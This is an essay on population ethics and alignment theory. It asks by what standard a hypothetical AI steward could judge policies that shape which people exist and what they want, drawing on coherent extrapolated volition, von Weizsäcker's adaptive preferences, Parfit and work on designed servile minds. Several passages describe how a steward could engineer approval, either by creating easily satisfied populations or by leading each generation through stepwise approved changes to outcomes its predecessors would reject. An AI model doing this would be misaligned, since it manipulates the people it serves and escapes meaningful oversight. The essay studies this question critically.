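Economists usually judge a policy by people's preferences. Von Weizsäcker compares preferences that the economy shapes to a measuring rod that changes length along with the table it is measuring. A governing AI has the same problem if it judges its policies by the approval of the people those policies produce. The obvious remedy is to judge a policy from a standpoint it didn't create. That might be the preferences of people alive before the policy, the preferences people would have if they knew more or if the AI had left them alone, an average of many standpoints, or the approval of each generation in turn.

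### What the present generation wants

The people alive when the steward chooses exist whichever policy it picks, and they already have preferences. They rate outcome B at 7, A at 5 and C at 1, so a steward that follows them picks B. If someone records these ratings before the steward starts work, the steward can't influence them. No one has to compare the satisfaction of very different kinds of minds, because only one group's ranking counts, though the people in that group still have to settle their own disagreements.

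B also has the highest capability level, but the standard does not guarantee this. If the present generation thought it holy to want very little, it might rate C at 9, and the steward would pick C.

The main drawback is that later people have no say. People living under policy D, for example, rate their own outcome at 3 and outcome A at 7. If the present generation rated D at 8, the steward would adopt D and keep it, although everyone living under it would object.

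Yudkowsky asks whether people of the past should have a veto over the future, and imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Some would be horrified that the federal government had forced every state to treat black people as people. Even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and might wonder whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led to that. Yudkowsky expects that something about the far future would horrify us too, however well things go. Arbital makes the same point with the example of ancient Greeks, who might have told a superintelligence to arrange glorious deaths in battle.

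One reply is that present people can want their descendants to have a say, and many do. But if the present generation tells the steward to do whatever later people want, the steward still has to decide which later people there will be. To guide that choice, the present generation would have to say more, for example by describing the kind of descendants it hopes for, and the steward would then be following its tastes again.

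It also matters which date we use to define the present generation. If it means the people alive when the steward starts work, then after three centuries the steward will be serving the wishes of the dead. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) describes Fernando, whose pension scheme offers to give a tenth of his payments to charity once he retires. He likes the idea now, but knows that by then he will prefer to leave the money to his children, and he can't reverse the decision. It is hard to say whether Fernando should bind himself, and the steward's case is harder because a generation that fixes its instructions also binds everybody else.

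### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is partly an attempt to use living people's wishes without being bound by their mistakes. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for the left-hand box, but the diamond is in the right-hand one. Giving him the left-hand box does what he asked but doesn't help him. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's "volition" is to get the right-hand box, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

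The AI would do this for everyone. It would imagine people with more knowledge, more time to think and a better character. It would also imagine that they had spent longer growing up together, because people form their views with other people, and a model of each person thinking alone would be inaccurate.

The AI would then measure three things about each extrapolated wish. "Spread" is how unpredictable the wish is. "Muddle" is how far it contradicts itself, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now. The AI would act where many people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly and few oppose them. It would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about, and a distant future self's "don't do that" would count for more than its "do this". (By the end of the paper Yudkowsky thought that these rules about agreement might not belong in the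 starting procedure, because they would make it too hard to replace that procedure with a better one.)

This improves on recording what people want today. The Greeks might have lost interest in death in battle if they had thought about it for long enough. The present generation might give C only 1 because it believes the C-people would be secretly miserable, and if that is false, C's rating would rise. It might also have overlooked something nasty about exploration, in which case B's rating would fall.

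But the AI needs a list of people whose wishes it will extrapolate. Arbital's version lists the people alive at the time. It leaves off the dead and nonhuman animals because they can't protest, and because the extrapolated wishes of the living would take them into account anyway if most people wanted that on reflection. It includes young children and uncontacted tribes, even though they have no power over the project, partly because they will actually be present in the future. Whichever people the steward brings about will also be present in the future, but nobody can say who they are until it has chosen a policy.

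If the steward counts only the preferences of people alive when it starts, its standard is what that generation would want if it were better informed. Later people still have no say, except to the extent that their ancestors, on reflection, would have given them one.

If the AI instead repeats the extrapolation every century with whoever is then alive, and it has chosen C, it will be extrapolating C-people. Knowing more and thinking faster won't give them a wish to explore, because their lack of interest doesn't rest on a mistake. The A-people and B-people aren't mistaken either, so extrapolation, which corrects errors, won't resolve the disagreement among the three groups.

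Counting people also gives them a reason to change the count, for instance by copying their own uploads before the AI decides whom to include.

A third possibility is to include everyone who might exist on the list, which requires some way to weight them. In a comment on Arbital's page, a reader describes several rival schemes, including equal weight for everyone alive, equal weight for everyone who has ever lived, and weight in proportion to present influence. A character in the comment who has many children wants weight for the people who would have existed in future generations. The reader doubts that any of these schemes is so natural that people would stop arguing for the others.

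Yudkowsky advises leaving a matter open when people's extrapolated wishes disagree. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, so the AI should prevent that, but people disagree about pizza toppings, so it should leave those alone. This works for toppings because people can choose their own, but they can't choose whether to have been born as A-people or C-people. A steward that declines to decide between the two groups will still have a housing policy, and that policy will affect which group is born.

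Yudkowsky's idea of muddle doesn't capture the problem either. His example is someone who won't want a banana tomorrow if they get one, but will complain bitterly if they don't. That resembles a self-defeating policy. The C-people are more like someone who will want a banana if and only if they get one, and once they exist, their wishes are not muddled at all.

### Who chooses the procedure

Somebody also has to write the first version of the procedure and decide how far to extrapolate people, what counts as thinking better, and in what order the imagined people hear the arguments, if the order affects what they conclude. Yudkowsky intends this version to be temporary. If the extrapolated people ask for a different procedure, the AI will switch to it.

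Yudkowsky admits that the starting point may still matter. Different starting procedures might all lead to the same final one, or they might settle on different final procedures, each best by its own criterion. In that case, he would accept any of them that led to a nice place to live. But these final procedures have the same defect as policies A, B and C. People would approve of each procedure as that procedure extrapolates them, and judging which of the resulting places is nice requires some further standard. Yudkowsky acknowledges the programmers' part in this, writing that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

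The programmers could check the result before letting the AI act on it. Yudkowsky considers a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. Arbital's Greeks show the difficulty. If they look, they see a future without glorious deaths and want to stop it, but if they refuse to look on principle, they may miss a fault in the program that would destroy the world. A Last Judge may well be worth having to catch such a fault, but he or she would belong to the present generation, and so would again let the values of the past veto the future.

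### What people would want without the AI

A different correction is to remove the AI's influence but not people's ignorance. The steward would ask what people would have wanted if it hadn't shaped them, and act on that.

Arbital rejects a simple version of this idea, in which the AI predicts what civilisation will think in a thousand years, because the AI itself affects what people will think by then. Predicting what people would think if the AI did nothing doesn't solve the problem, because people's wants can still be bad without an AI's influence. For example, people might tinker with their own brains and accidentally leave themselves in permanent bliss.

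The phrase "without the AI" is also unclear when the AI steward already governs. If it has been in charge for two hundred years, the phrase could mean several things.

- Nobody ever built the steward. History would then have gone differently for two centuries, perhaps with a war or a rival AI in it, and almost none of today's citizens would exist to want anything.
- The steward switches itself off this morning. The citizens exist, but they grew up under it, so their wants already carry its influence. They would also be people whose hospitals and courts had just stopped working, and would chiefly want those back.
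- The steward goes on running things but stops trying to influence anyone. It still has to decide what schools teach and who gets fertility treatment, and those decisions shape people whatever it intends.
- The steward applies the laws of the last human government. Those laws might say nothing about copying uploads, and somebody would have to decide what they imply.

These would lead to different people with different wants, so choosing the baseline may also mean choosing between A and B. Carroll and colleagues found inaction hard to define even for an AI assistant, where the user's life before the assistant could serve as a baseline.

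A similar question arises in families. We can sensibly ask what a ten-year-old girl would want if her parents hadn't sent her to ballet lessons, but it makes little sense to ask what she would want if nobody had brought her up.

The ballet question has an answer because it removes only one influence. A steward could be tested in the same way. If it ran an advertising campaign in a randomly chosen half of its towns, the other towns would show roughly what people would have wanted without the campaign. This could detect a steward that was pushing people towards a particular policy. But people in both sets of towns would have grown up under the steward, so the comparison couldn't measure how that had affected them.

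Arbital's own suggestion is to specify which kinds of change in people's views are improvements, such as those that come from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better. That seems to me the right sort of thing to specify, and it doesn't need a world without the AI.

 But the changes still have to happen to somebody, and the steward has yet to learn whose views it should start from.

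### Averaging over selves and over populations

If no single standpoint is right, the steward could combine several. Pettigrew proposes this for individuals in a short essay, *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), which treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves. The present self makes the decisions for now and will later hand that power to its successor, so it should give the other selves' values some weight.

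Let *u*ᵢ(*o*) be the value that self *i* places on outcome *o*, and let *w*ᵢ be that self's weight, where the weights add up to 1. The value of the outcome to the whole person is then

*w*₁*u*₁(*o*) + *w*₂*u*₂(*o*) + … + *w*ₖ*u*ₖ(*o*)

If a person's values never change, every *u*ᵢ is the same and the weights make no difference.

In one of Pettigrew's examples, Aneri can become a conservation officer or a police officer. Conservation suits her present values better. But police work would make her value conformity more, and it would then suit her slightly better than conservation does now. Suppose she now rates conservation at 7 and police work at 4, and that as a police officer she would rate police work at 8. If she takes the conservation job, her values stay the same and the outcome is worth 7. If she joins the police and gives her present self a weight of *w*, the outcome is worth 4*w*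 + 8(1 − *w*). That is more than 7 only if *w* is below a quarter.

Pettigrew lets people choose *w* for themselves, within limits. Future selves must get some weight because the decision affects them, and past selves must get some if they made sacrifices that benefit the present self. This latitude seems harmless in Aneri's case, since it is her life, but a steward would be using it to decide who exists.

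The rule extends to a steward if we replace the selves with populations. If we count only the present generation and the people the policy would produce, averaging amounts to adding up everyone's approval. A present generation outnumbered by *n* to one has a weight of 1/(*n* + 1), and C still wins once *n* is above 4.

The alternative is to let every possible population judge every policy, including the populations that will never exist. This does produce a standpoint that stays the same whatever the steward chooses. Here are the averages with equal weights:

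| | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-people, B-people and C-people | 6.33 | 6 | 5 |
| The same three and the present generation | 6 | 6.25 | 4 |

The steward picks A if it leaves out the present generation's preferences. If it includes them and splits the remaining weight equally among the three new populations, it picks B once the present generation has more than a seventh of the total. The choice therefore depends on the weights, and there is no obvious reason to give the present generation a tenth, which leads to A, rather than a fifth, which leads to B.

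The ratings also have to be on a common scale. Pettigrew considers one way to do this, the zero–one rule, which rescales each self's values so that its worst option scores 0 and its best scores 1. In this example the rule changes neither winner. It removes C's advantage when each group rates only its own outcome, because all three groups then score 1. But this assumes that everyone's best option satisfies them equally, which is a large assumption about minds that a steward designed.

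Another weakness of equal weights is that the result depends on how the steward lists the populations. Suppose the steward adds two more populations of C-people who differ from the originals only in eye colour and give the same ratings. C now wins, with an average of 7 over the five populations against 6.2 for A and 5.6 for B, because the steward has listed the same sort of people three times.

If we tried to prevent this by counting every possible population and giving each mind equal weight, their preferences would cancel out, because for any possible mind that ranks the outcomes one way, we can describe another that ranks them the opposite way. We could instead weight each population by how likely it is to exist, but that depends on what the steward will do. A steward that was certain to pick C would give all the weight to the C-people, who would approve.

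### Should people who will never exist have a say?

The case for giving them weight is that the verdict otherwise depends on the choice itself. Before the steward decides, the A-people and C-people are in the same position, so it seems arbitrary to consult only whichever group results from the choice.

But Pettigrew's reason for giving weight to future selves is that the decision affects them. If the steward picks B, no A-people will exist to be affected, so nobody will be disappointed that an A-person would have found B dull. Bykvist's objection to counting the dislikes of selves who never lead a life applies with more force here, because those selves at least belong to somebody who exists.

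The imagined ratings can still be useful as criticism. An A-person would give C a 3, perhaps because the C-people have no close friends. That is equally useful to know whether or not anyone will ever be an A-person. We then need to judge whether the complaint is a good one, and giving the rating a weight of a third or a quarter doesn't help us do that.

Averaging also doesn't account for how each group acquired its preferences. It would give the same result whether the B-people had come to love exploration by exploring or the steward had installed the taste at birth. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, remarks that philosophers had written at length about the problem changing values pose for rational choice but had hardly considered what they mean for autonomy.

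### One approved step at a time

The steward could also make changes in small steps, taking each step only if the people living at the time preferred it to staying as they were. It would then not need a standpoint outside history, and no generation would have to live with a change that its predecessors had imposed against the wishes of everyone alive at the time.

The order of the steps matters even in the three-policy example. Suppose the present generation rates its own situation at 4. If the steward offers A first, people accept, because they rate A at 5, and the resulting A-people then turn down B and C. If the steward offers B first, people accept that, and the resulting B-people turn down A and C. The steward obeys the rule in both cases, but it determines the outcome by choosing which policy to offer first.

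Von Weizsäcker gives the most careful account of when approved steps add up to progress. It relies on the idea of "adaptive preferences", a phrase Elster used as a criticism but von Weizsäcker uses for a pattern in how wants change that he thinks is common and useful.

Suppose a person consumes the same collection of goods, *x*, for long enough that their preferences settle down. Those are the preferences that *x* induces. Preferences are adaptive if, for any *x* and *y*:

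whenever someone used to *x* prefers *y* to *x*, they will still prefer *y* to *x* once they are used to *y*.

For example, if I live in Berlin and would rather live in Paris, I will still prefer Paris after moving there. People whose tastes never change also satisfy the definition. It doesn't require people to like whatever they have, since somebody might live in Berlin forever and always prefer Paris.

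An improving sequence is a series of situations in which people prefer each situation to the previous one, judging by the preferences that the previous one gave them. The danger is that such a sequence could return to where it started, leaving no overall progress even though every step looked like an improvement. Von Weizsäcker's first theorem rules this out if preferences are adaptive and meet some further conditions, mainly that small changes in goods or tastes don't cause sudden reversals of preference and that people always want more.

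The full proof is long, but he gives a short one for a special case, in which we can measure satisfaction on one scale and people enjoy any situation most when they are used to it. Write *U*(*y*; *x*) for the satisfaction that someone used to *x* gets from *y*. For an improving sequence that begins *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂:

*U*(*x*₀; *x*₀) < *U*(*x*₁; *x*₀) ≤ *U*(*x*₁; *x*₁) < *U*(*x*₂; *x*₁) ≤ *U*(*x*₂; *x*₂)

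The strict inequalities hold because people prefer each step when they take it. The others hold because people then get used to the new situation and like it at least as much as before. So people's satisfaction with their own situation rises at every step, and the sequence can never return to *x*₀, where satisfaction was lower.

### A cycle in which everyone approves

Adaptive preferences aren't enough without the further conditions. Von Weizsäcker shows this with three options and three rankings. The table below adds numbers and a story in which a steward can house its people in villages, cities or virtual worlds, each of which produces its own tastes.

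| | Villages | Cities | Virtual worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating by villagers | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Rating by city people | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Rating by virtual people | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose villagers and city people both prefer cities to villages, city people and virtual people both prefer virtual worlds to cities, and virtual people and villagers both prefer villages to virtual worlds. These preferences are adaptive in von Weizsäcker's sense, yet the steward can move everyone from villages to cities to virtual worlds and back to villages, with their approval at each step. The short proof doesn't apply, because virtual people rate village life more highly than villagers do. The full theorem doesn't apply either, because there are only three options, with nothing in between.

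The steward could even leave people worse off. Suppose that each unit of wealth a population loses lowers all its ratings by one point, and that the steward takes half a unit at every move. Villagers rate their present life at 2 and life in the cities, after the loss, at 2.5, so they agree to go. The next two moves are equally popular. People are then back in their villages and 1.5 units poorer, which the original villagers would rate at 0.5. Although everybody approved of every move, no population in the sequence would think the result better than the original villages.

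An earlier paper by von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, has a name for people who can easily get caught in such a circle. Their preferences are "anti-adaptive", meaning that a situation appeals to them less once they are used to it, so that they value change for its own sake. (That paper also uses "adaptive preferences" as a label for the absence of circles, which the 2013 paper instead tries to derive.)

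### What the theorems leave to the steward

Von Weizsäcker's second theorem runs in the other direction. It applies when no improving sequence is circular and what people end up buying with a given budget doesn't depend on their initial tastes. There is then a fixed ranking of situations, *V*, such that an improving sequence leads from *x* to *y* exactly when *V*(*y*) is greater than *V*(*x*). The ranking stays the same while people's tastes change, so it looks like the fixed standard that the steward needed.

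A steward serving one consumer who met these conditions could lead that person only to situations that rank higher in *V*. It could still choose among those, and where people end up sometimes depends on where they began. When it does, von Weizsäcker thinks a consumer will very likely settle on something better than the nearby alternatives but not the best available.

The economist Christoph Vanberg, in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, questions the value of the ranking. The ranking relies on an "Improvement Axiom", which holds that people offered a choice between an improving sequence and staying where they are will prefer the sequence, even though they know their tastes will change. The axiom is plausible for learning the piano, but less so for alcohol and tobacco, where people may prefer each step when they take it and still not want to start. Vanberg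 also points out that the ranking could justify coercion. If *y* ranks above *x* and people refuse to move directly to *y*, an official could say that they are mistaken about their interests and force them.

Von Weizsäcker expects entrepreneurs in markets to launch projects that most citizens would reject beforehand but accept afterwards, and he comes close to welcoming this. He counts it as a reason to leave such decisions to many separate people. Allowing a single steward to do the same would permit any policy that changes people's preferences so that they later accept it.

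The theorems also assume the same consumers throughout. In the 2013 paper, only a person's own past consumption affects their tastes. The 2005 paper sketches an extension to people who influence one another, but the number of people is fixed, and nobody is born or dies. Adaptive preferences are plausible for one person because people get used to things. When one population replaces another, the newcomers haven't adapted from the earlier tastes, and their own can bear any relation to their predecessors'. There is also a technical obstacle, because von Weizsäcker couldn't extend his proof to goods that, like people, come only in whole numbers.

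A steward's control over upbringing and design is a more serious problem. The ranking *V* depends on which tastes each situation induces. The theorems take this relationship as given, but a steward can change it. It can lead people towards a distant outcome by raising each generation to want the next step, so that the people living at the time approve of every step.

It can do this without breaking von Weizsäcker's rules. Suppose the A-people already exist, and the steward puts nine intermediate populations between them and the C-people, each with slightly fewer wants than the last. People's satisfaction with their own outcome rises by 0.1 at each step, from 9 to 10, and each population rates the next outcome 0.05 above its own. Capability falls by 0.4 at each step, from 6 to 2. The A-people would have rated C at 3, but nobody asks them to choose it. The sequence satisfies the short proof's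 condition if no population rates any of these outcomes higher than the people living in it do. It then follows from the proof that no series of approved steps leads back from C to A.

The A-people might refuse the first step if the steward told them where the tenth would lead. A rule requiring it to tell them would be a sensible safeguard against being led there by stages. But it would also give the A-people a say over people who live ten steps later. Those people might have good reasons for wanting to be there that the A-people can't yet appreciate.

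## Comparing populations by total welfare, and people made easy to please

Each standpoint considered so far is that of the present generation, the people a policy produces, or some average of possible populations. An impersonal ranking avoids choosing among them by comparing how well off people would be under each policy, whoever they are. This deals with the loop through identity, but whether it also deals with the loop through preferences depends on what "well off" means.

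### Better for whoever exists

Parfit used his example of two medical programmes to argue that it makes no moral difference whether a choice benefits particular people or causes better-off people to exist instead. If he was right, a steward doesn't have to work out who would exist under each policy, or whether an upload is the same person as the original.

In an online essay on the identity of AI systems, Hause considers a programmer who can give an AI a happy or a sad disposition. Nobody knows whether the programmer would be choosing between two dispositions for one AI or between two different AIs. Parfit holds that the reason to choose the happy disposition is equally strong either way. Hause reports that many philosophers now think the reason is weaker if the choice decides who will exist. Their view leaves programmers, and stewards, much more freedom in such choices.

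Hare gets a similar result while keeping the idea that a good policy is better *for* someone. In Hare's example, a safety officer named Tess introduces tough seat belt rules, and a year later injuries in car accidents are less severe. A critic points out that accidents depend on split-second timing. If Tess had banned seat belts, this year's victims would have left home a few seconds earlier, and most would not have had an accident. So she made things worse for those particular people. But she still did her job, which was to make things better for accident victims, whoever they turned out to be. A steward could similarly aim to make things better for "the next generation".

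Boonin replies that Tess's job could be either to ensure that accident victims lose less health, or to ensure that they end up healthier than the people who would otherwise have been victims. Only the first reading is plausible, since nobody would praise Tess for redirecting accidents towards fitter drivers. But choosing between possible children requires the second reading. Boonin compares the second reading to a new doctor with twice as many applicants as places, who could do best for the health of "my patients" by accepting only healthy ones.

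Hare's defenders can answer that creating a child differs from accepting a patient. Still, a steward who chooses the C-people because they will be so satisfied is uncomfortably similar to a doctor who chooses healthy patients, since both get good results by selecting whom to serve.

Another of Hare's arguments doesn't rely on roles. It starts from a long series of outcomes, each with one person in it. Each person differs very slightly from the one before and is slightly better off. If someone could have been slightly different and still been the same person, then any two neighbours are the same person, and the later outcome is better for that person. So the last outcome is better than the first, even if the people in those two are entirely different. This assumes that "better than" carries over from step to step, which most people accept. It also takes the measure of welfare as given. If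 the measure is satisfaction, such a series leads from the A-people, at 9, to the C-people, at 10.

### Totals and averages

Let *w*ᵢ be the welfare of person *i*, and let *n* be the number of people who ever live. The two best-known impersonal rankings use

total welfare = *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ

average welfare = (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ) / *n*

They agree whenever every policy leads to the same number of people, as in the example of policies A, B and C. But a steward can also influence how many people there are, and then the two can disagree.

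Ranking populations by total welfare leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion: for any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. For example, ten billion people with a welfare of 80 each have a total of 800 billion, while a trillion people with a welfare of 1 each have a total of 1,000 billion.

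Ranking by average welfare avoids this but has other odd results. One person at 81 would be better than ten billion at 80. It can also be better to add a life with negative welfare than several good ones. If ten people each have a welfare of 10, adding one person at −1 lowers the average to 9, while adding twenty people at 5 lowers it to about 6.7.

Parfit concluded that the correct theory, which he called Theory X, would not be person-affecting, but he never found it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some impersonal theories that explain the non-identity cases also imply the repugnant conclusion. A few philosophers, including Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer, accept that conclusion.

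### Why people with few wants score highest

If welfare consists in getting what one wants, C has both the highest total and the highest average, for the same reason that Bykvist's comparison of lives favoured it. The impersonal ranking removes the question of who exists, but the steward still decides what those people want.

C-people may also need fewer resources. If the resources that support one A-person would support five C-people, the steward can choose between a total welfare of 9 and a total of 50.

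Shulman and Bostrom give extreme examples of minds made easy to please. Somebody could build a digital mind that wants only that there be at least fourteen stars, or only that a particular red button be pressed at least once. The first desire is already satisfied, and one press would satisfy the second, even for a billion minds if they all wanted the same button pressed.

Many philosophers who equate welfare with satisfied preferences would exclude some preferences, such as sadistic ones. Some would also exclude unreasonable ones, such as an obsession with counting the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns. Others require people to endorse their own preferences. Shulman and Bostrom think a designer could satisfy these conditions by creating minds that want friendship, knowledge and achievement, approve of wanting them, and live in a virtual world where all three come easily.

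Putting everyone's preferences on an equal scale doesn't help much either. The zero–one rule removes a C-person's lead over an A-person, but five C-people still score 5 against one A-person's 1. Shulman and Bostrom add that such rules may give a digital thermostat as much weight as a complex mind.

### Avoiding frustration instead of creating satisfaction

In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998), the philosopher Christoph Fehige argues for antifrustrationism, the view that a satisfied preference is exactly as good as no preference, and only frustrated preferences make the world worse. He writes that "we have obligations to make preferrers satisfied, but no obligations to make satisfied preferrers."

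This gives a steward no reason to produce large numbers of contented minds, since a billion satisfied button-wishers are no better than none. But C still ranks first. If each point by which a rating falls short of 10 counts as one unit of frustration, each A-person has 1 unit, each B-person 2 and each C-person none.

A world with nobody in it also has no frustration, so on Fehige's view it is as good as a world of C-people and better than a world of A-people, who rate their lives at 9 out of 10. Fehige can reply that the present generation may badly want descendants, so an empty future would frustrate them. If they would rate that future at 0, it involves 10 units of frustration for each of them. Policy A involves 5 units for each present person and 1 for each new person, so an empty future is better once the A-people outnumber the present generation by more than five to one. Policy C involves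 only 9 units for each present person, however many C-people there are.

Goodin (1991), in *Actual Preferences, Actual People*, objects to a different part of the calculation. He argues that maximising the satisfaction of wants treats them as "disembodied entities" with moral claims of their own. Wants belong to particular people, and he thinks we should care about how those people's lives go, including whether they fulfil their projects.

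That is a good reason not to give an existing person a craving for the red button and then press it, since the craving has nothing to do with their projects and satisfying it would hardly improve their life. The reason is weaker against creating C-people, whose whole lives are based on their few wants. Counting only actual people wouldn't exclude the C-people either, because they are the actual people if the steward chooses C.

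### Pleasure, and how anyone would measure it

If welfare is pleasure, pressing the red button doesn't benefit a mind that feels nothing when it is pressed. To increase total welfare, a steward would have to make minds that enjoy their lives.

Shulman and Bostrom expect that designers could do this far better than evolution has. Boredom and tolerance wear down human enjoyment, and hunger limits the pleasure of food. Human pain may also be more intense than human pleasure, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters nearly as much. A designed mind needn't have these limits, and its pleasures might be as intense as the pain of the worst torture. If the C-people's contentment includes steady delight, they will score highest on this measure too.

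The steward does have to establish that the minds feel something, which is difficult. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) first ask whether AI systems have mental states, because every major theory of welfare depends on mental states to some extent. They don't claim to prove that AI systems have welfare, but they think the uncertainty is already large enough to change how people should treat these systems.

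Researchers have also begun to look for ways to measure welfare. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) compares the preferences AI models state with the choices they make in a virtual environment, and generally finds strong correlations. The test uses preference satisfaction as a stand-in for welfare, which is a reasonable starting point because on many theories the two go together. But if a steward designs minds to want little and to report this accurately, their words and choices will match, and the match will show only that their preferences are stable.

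*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) gives developers a practical reason to care about such measurements. It argues that welfare-like states, if AI systems have them, are relevant to safety because they affect how those systems behave, whatever their moral status. This effect on behavior could also give developers a reason to build contented systems regardless of whether contentment is good for them.

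### Lists of things that are good for people

Other theories hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. These goods typically include knowledge, achievement, friendship and virtue. C-people, with a capability level of 2, would probably have little of most of these, and B-people would probably have the most. This is the first measure on which C clearly loses.

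The difficulty is where to get the list. If the steward asks the C-people, they will write a short one. If it asks the present generation, it will again be judging later people by their ancestors' tastes. The list therefore needs a justification that doesn't depend on who wants the things on it, and people will disagree about what that justification is.

Some philosophers base welfare on a creature's nature, and say that a creature flourishes when it exercises its characteristic capacities or achieves its purpose. This works badly for designed minds. Shulman and Bostrom note that a digital mind's purpose might come from its creator's intentions. A steward that made people for a quiet life with few wants could then truthfully say that they were flourishing.

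A steward that tried to maximise the goods on a list could also create strange people. Shulman and Bostrom imagine reducing friendship to loyalty, mutual understanding and a shared history, and reassembling these in the most efficient form. They also imagine beings who pursue ever more elaborate projects without tiring, and others who never do anything wrong. Setting a minimum for each good instead would give the steward less reason to create such people.

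### People designed to enjoy serving

Philosophers have tested many of these ideas by imagining artificial people who love working for others. In *Designing People to Serve*, Petersen (2011) defends creating them. He imagines a "Person-o-Matic", a machine that makes people out of metal or living tissue, with whatever inborn desires the buyer chooses.

Petersen imagines a machine that makes people. The first button makes an ordinary baby, which seems no worse than fertility treatment. The next button makes someone who dislikes tobacco or loves sculpting. Evolution might produce such people in a few hundred million years, and nobody would think that made them less free. The machine could make an exact copy of one of them today, and Petersen thinks it would be odd if the copy were less free. He then moves to a person who loves making others happy, and finally to one who loves doing laundry.

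Petersen doubts that the laundry lover would have a poor life, provided there is plenty of laundry, and says that if nudity became fashionable, we would owe the laundry lover some unnecessarily dirty clothes to wash. But if the sculptor's life would be better, who is wronged when we make the laundry lover instead? It can't be the laundry lover, who wouldn't exist if we had pressed the sculptor's button.

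The impersonal answer is that making the laundry lover *instead of* the sculptor could be wrong because it leads to less well-being overall. Petersen finds this plausible, but the buyer could press both buttons and make both people. If it is wrong to add a good life whenever a better one is possible, then humans should stop having children as soon as the machine can make people capable of higher pleasures.

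This is a strong reply on behalf of a private buyer, but a steward has limited energy and space. Once these are fully used, each laundry lover takes up resources that could have supported somebody else. The steward can't press every button, so it has to compare the two lives, and the laundry lover may well be easier to satisfy.

John Stuart Mill's distinction between higher and lower pleasures may not favour the sculptor over the laundry lover. For Mill, the higher of two pleasures is the one that people who have experienced both prefer, and a laundry lover might try Shakespeare and go back to the laundry. In a footnote, Petersen adds that Mill goes by what most such people prefer, so the answer would depend on how many people of each type the machine had made. A steward could therefore make laundry a higher pleasure by creating enough people who love it.

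Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, disagree with Petersen over self-respect. They don't object that the servants could have been happier, since they don't think people are obliged to create the happiest children possible. Their example is a talking cow from the novelist Douglas Adams, which introduces itself to diners as the dish of the day and is offended when one of them orders a salad. The cow deserves to be treated as the diners' equal but values its life less than their dinner, and Schwitzgebel and Garza blame its designers for that.

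They also describe a robot butler, Robo-Jeeves, who takes on every desire of his owner, Wooster. If Wooster's preferences are circular, the butler's must be too. If Wooster dies, Robo-Jeeves has to reorganise everything he wants, whereas Wooster could lose Robo-Jeeves and carry on much as before.

Schwitzgebel and Garza are less sure about Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft whose designers gave it a strong desire to dive into the Sun and send back scientific data. The mission is worthwhile, and Sun Probe doesn't put anyone else's whims above its own life. They compare it with Second Probe, which grows up with robot parents, goes to school, considers other values and eventually chooses the same mission. The two may end up identical except for their memories, but only Second Probe had a chance to choose differently. Schwitzgebel and Garza therefore propose that any AI with a human-like ability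 to reflect on its values should have time to explore others and perhaps change its mind.

If the probes enjoy their dives equally, a ranking by pleasure at that moment rates them equally, so the difference between them has to come from something other than their welfare at the time. The C-people serve nobody and may respect themselves. They would probably still have the same few wants after a period of exploration.

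In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) considers AI servants in unusually favourable conditions. They are joyful, free to leave, never have to do anything immoral, and have wanted to serve from the start, so nobody has overwritten any earlier desires. He argues that creating them would still impair their autonomy in two ways.

One concerns their desires, which all derive from someone else's. A servant vacuums because a human wants a clean room and cooks because a human wants to eat. Bales compares the servant to the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife who wears what her husband likes and invites the guests he wants. Even she has some desires of her own, unlike the servant.

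The other concerns the origin of their desires, which their creators gave them because those desires serve the creators. To show that history matters, Bales uses a case from the philosopher Alfred Mele, in which a dean hypnotises a relaxed academic to make her as industrious as a colleague. The two now have much the same psychology, but only the colleague seems to be governing herself. Bales acknowledges that theories basing autonomy on history and relationships are controversial.

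Bales answers the non-identity problem by arguing that an act can be wrong without leaving anyone worse off. For example, a husband who changes his wife's restaurant order while she is in the restroom can wrong her even if the meal he chooses is just as good for her. Bales also follows the philosopher Doran Smolkin, who holds that creators can wrong people by giving them lives that lack a central good, such as autonomy. This is a reason not to create willing servants, though other reasons could outweigh it.

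Petersen and Bales both end by admitting they may be wrong. Petersen sometimes still feels that something is fishy about the buttons. Bales worries that autonomy might matter only because of some feature of human psychology or culture.

Bales's first objection doesn't apply to the C-people, because their wants don't derive from the steward's. The force of the second depends on why the steward made them. If it wanted to raise its own approval rating, the objection applies, since they have their desires because those desires are useful to it. If it made them this way because it believed a life with few wants was best for them, the objection is weaker, because Bales thinks creators can respect a creature's autonomy if they choose its goals for its own good and leave it real freedom. The same population might therefore be objectionable or acceptable depending on the steward's motive, so the second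 objection works better as a rule for the steward's conduct than as a way of ranking outcomes.

### Minds that get more from the same resources

Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. Giving a being preferences that are easy to satisfy is only one way to make it a super-beneficiary. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. If these minds also ran thousands of times faster than humans, each would experience thousands of years per calendar year.

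If welfare rises more slowly than resource use as minds get larger, a steward that maximises total welfare should build vast numbers of tiny minds. If welfare rises faster, the steward should build a few enormous ones. It would be a coincidence if human minds were exactly the right size, so on most theories of welfare the steward would have little reason to go on creating humans.

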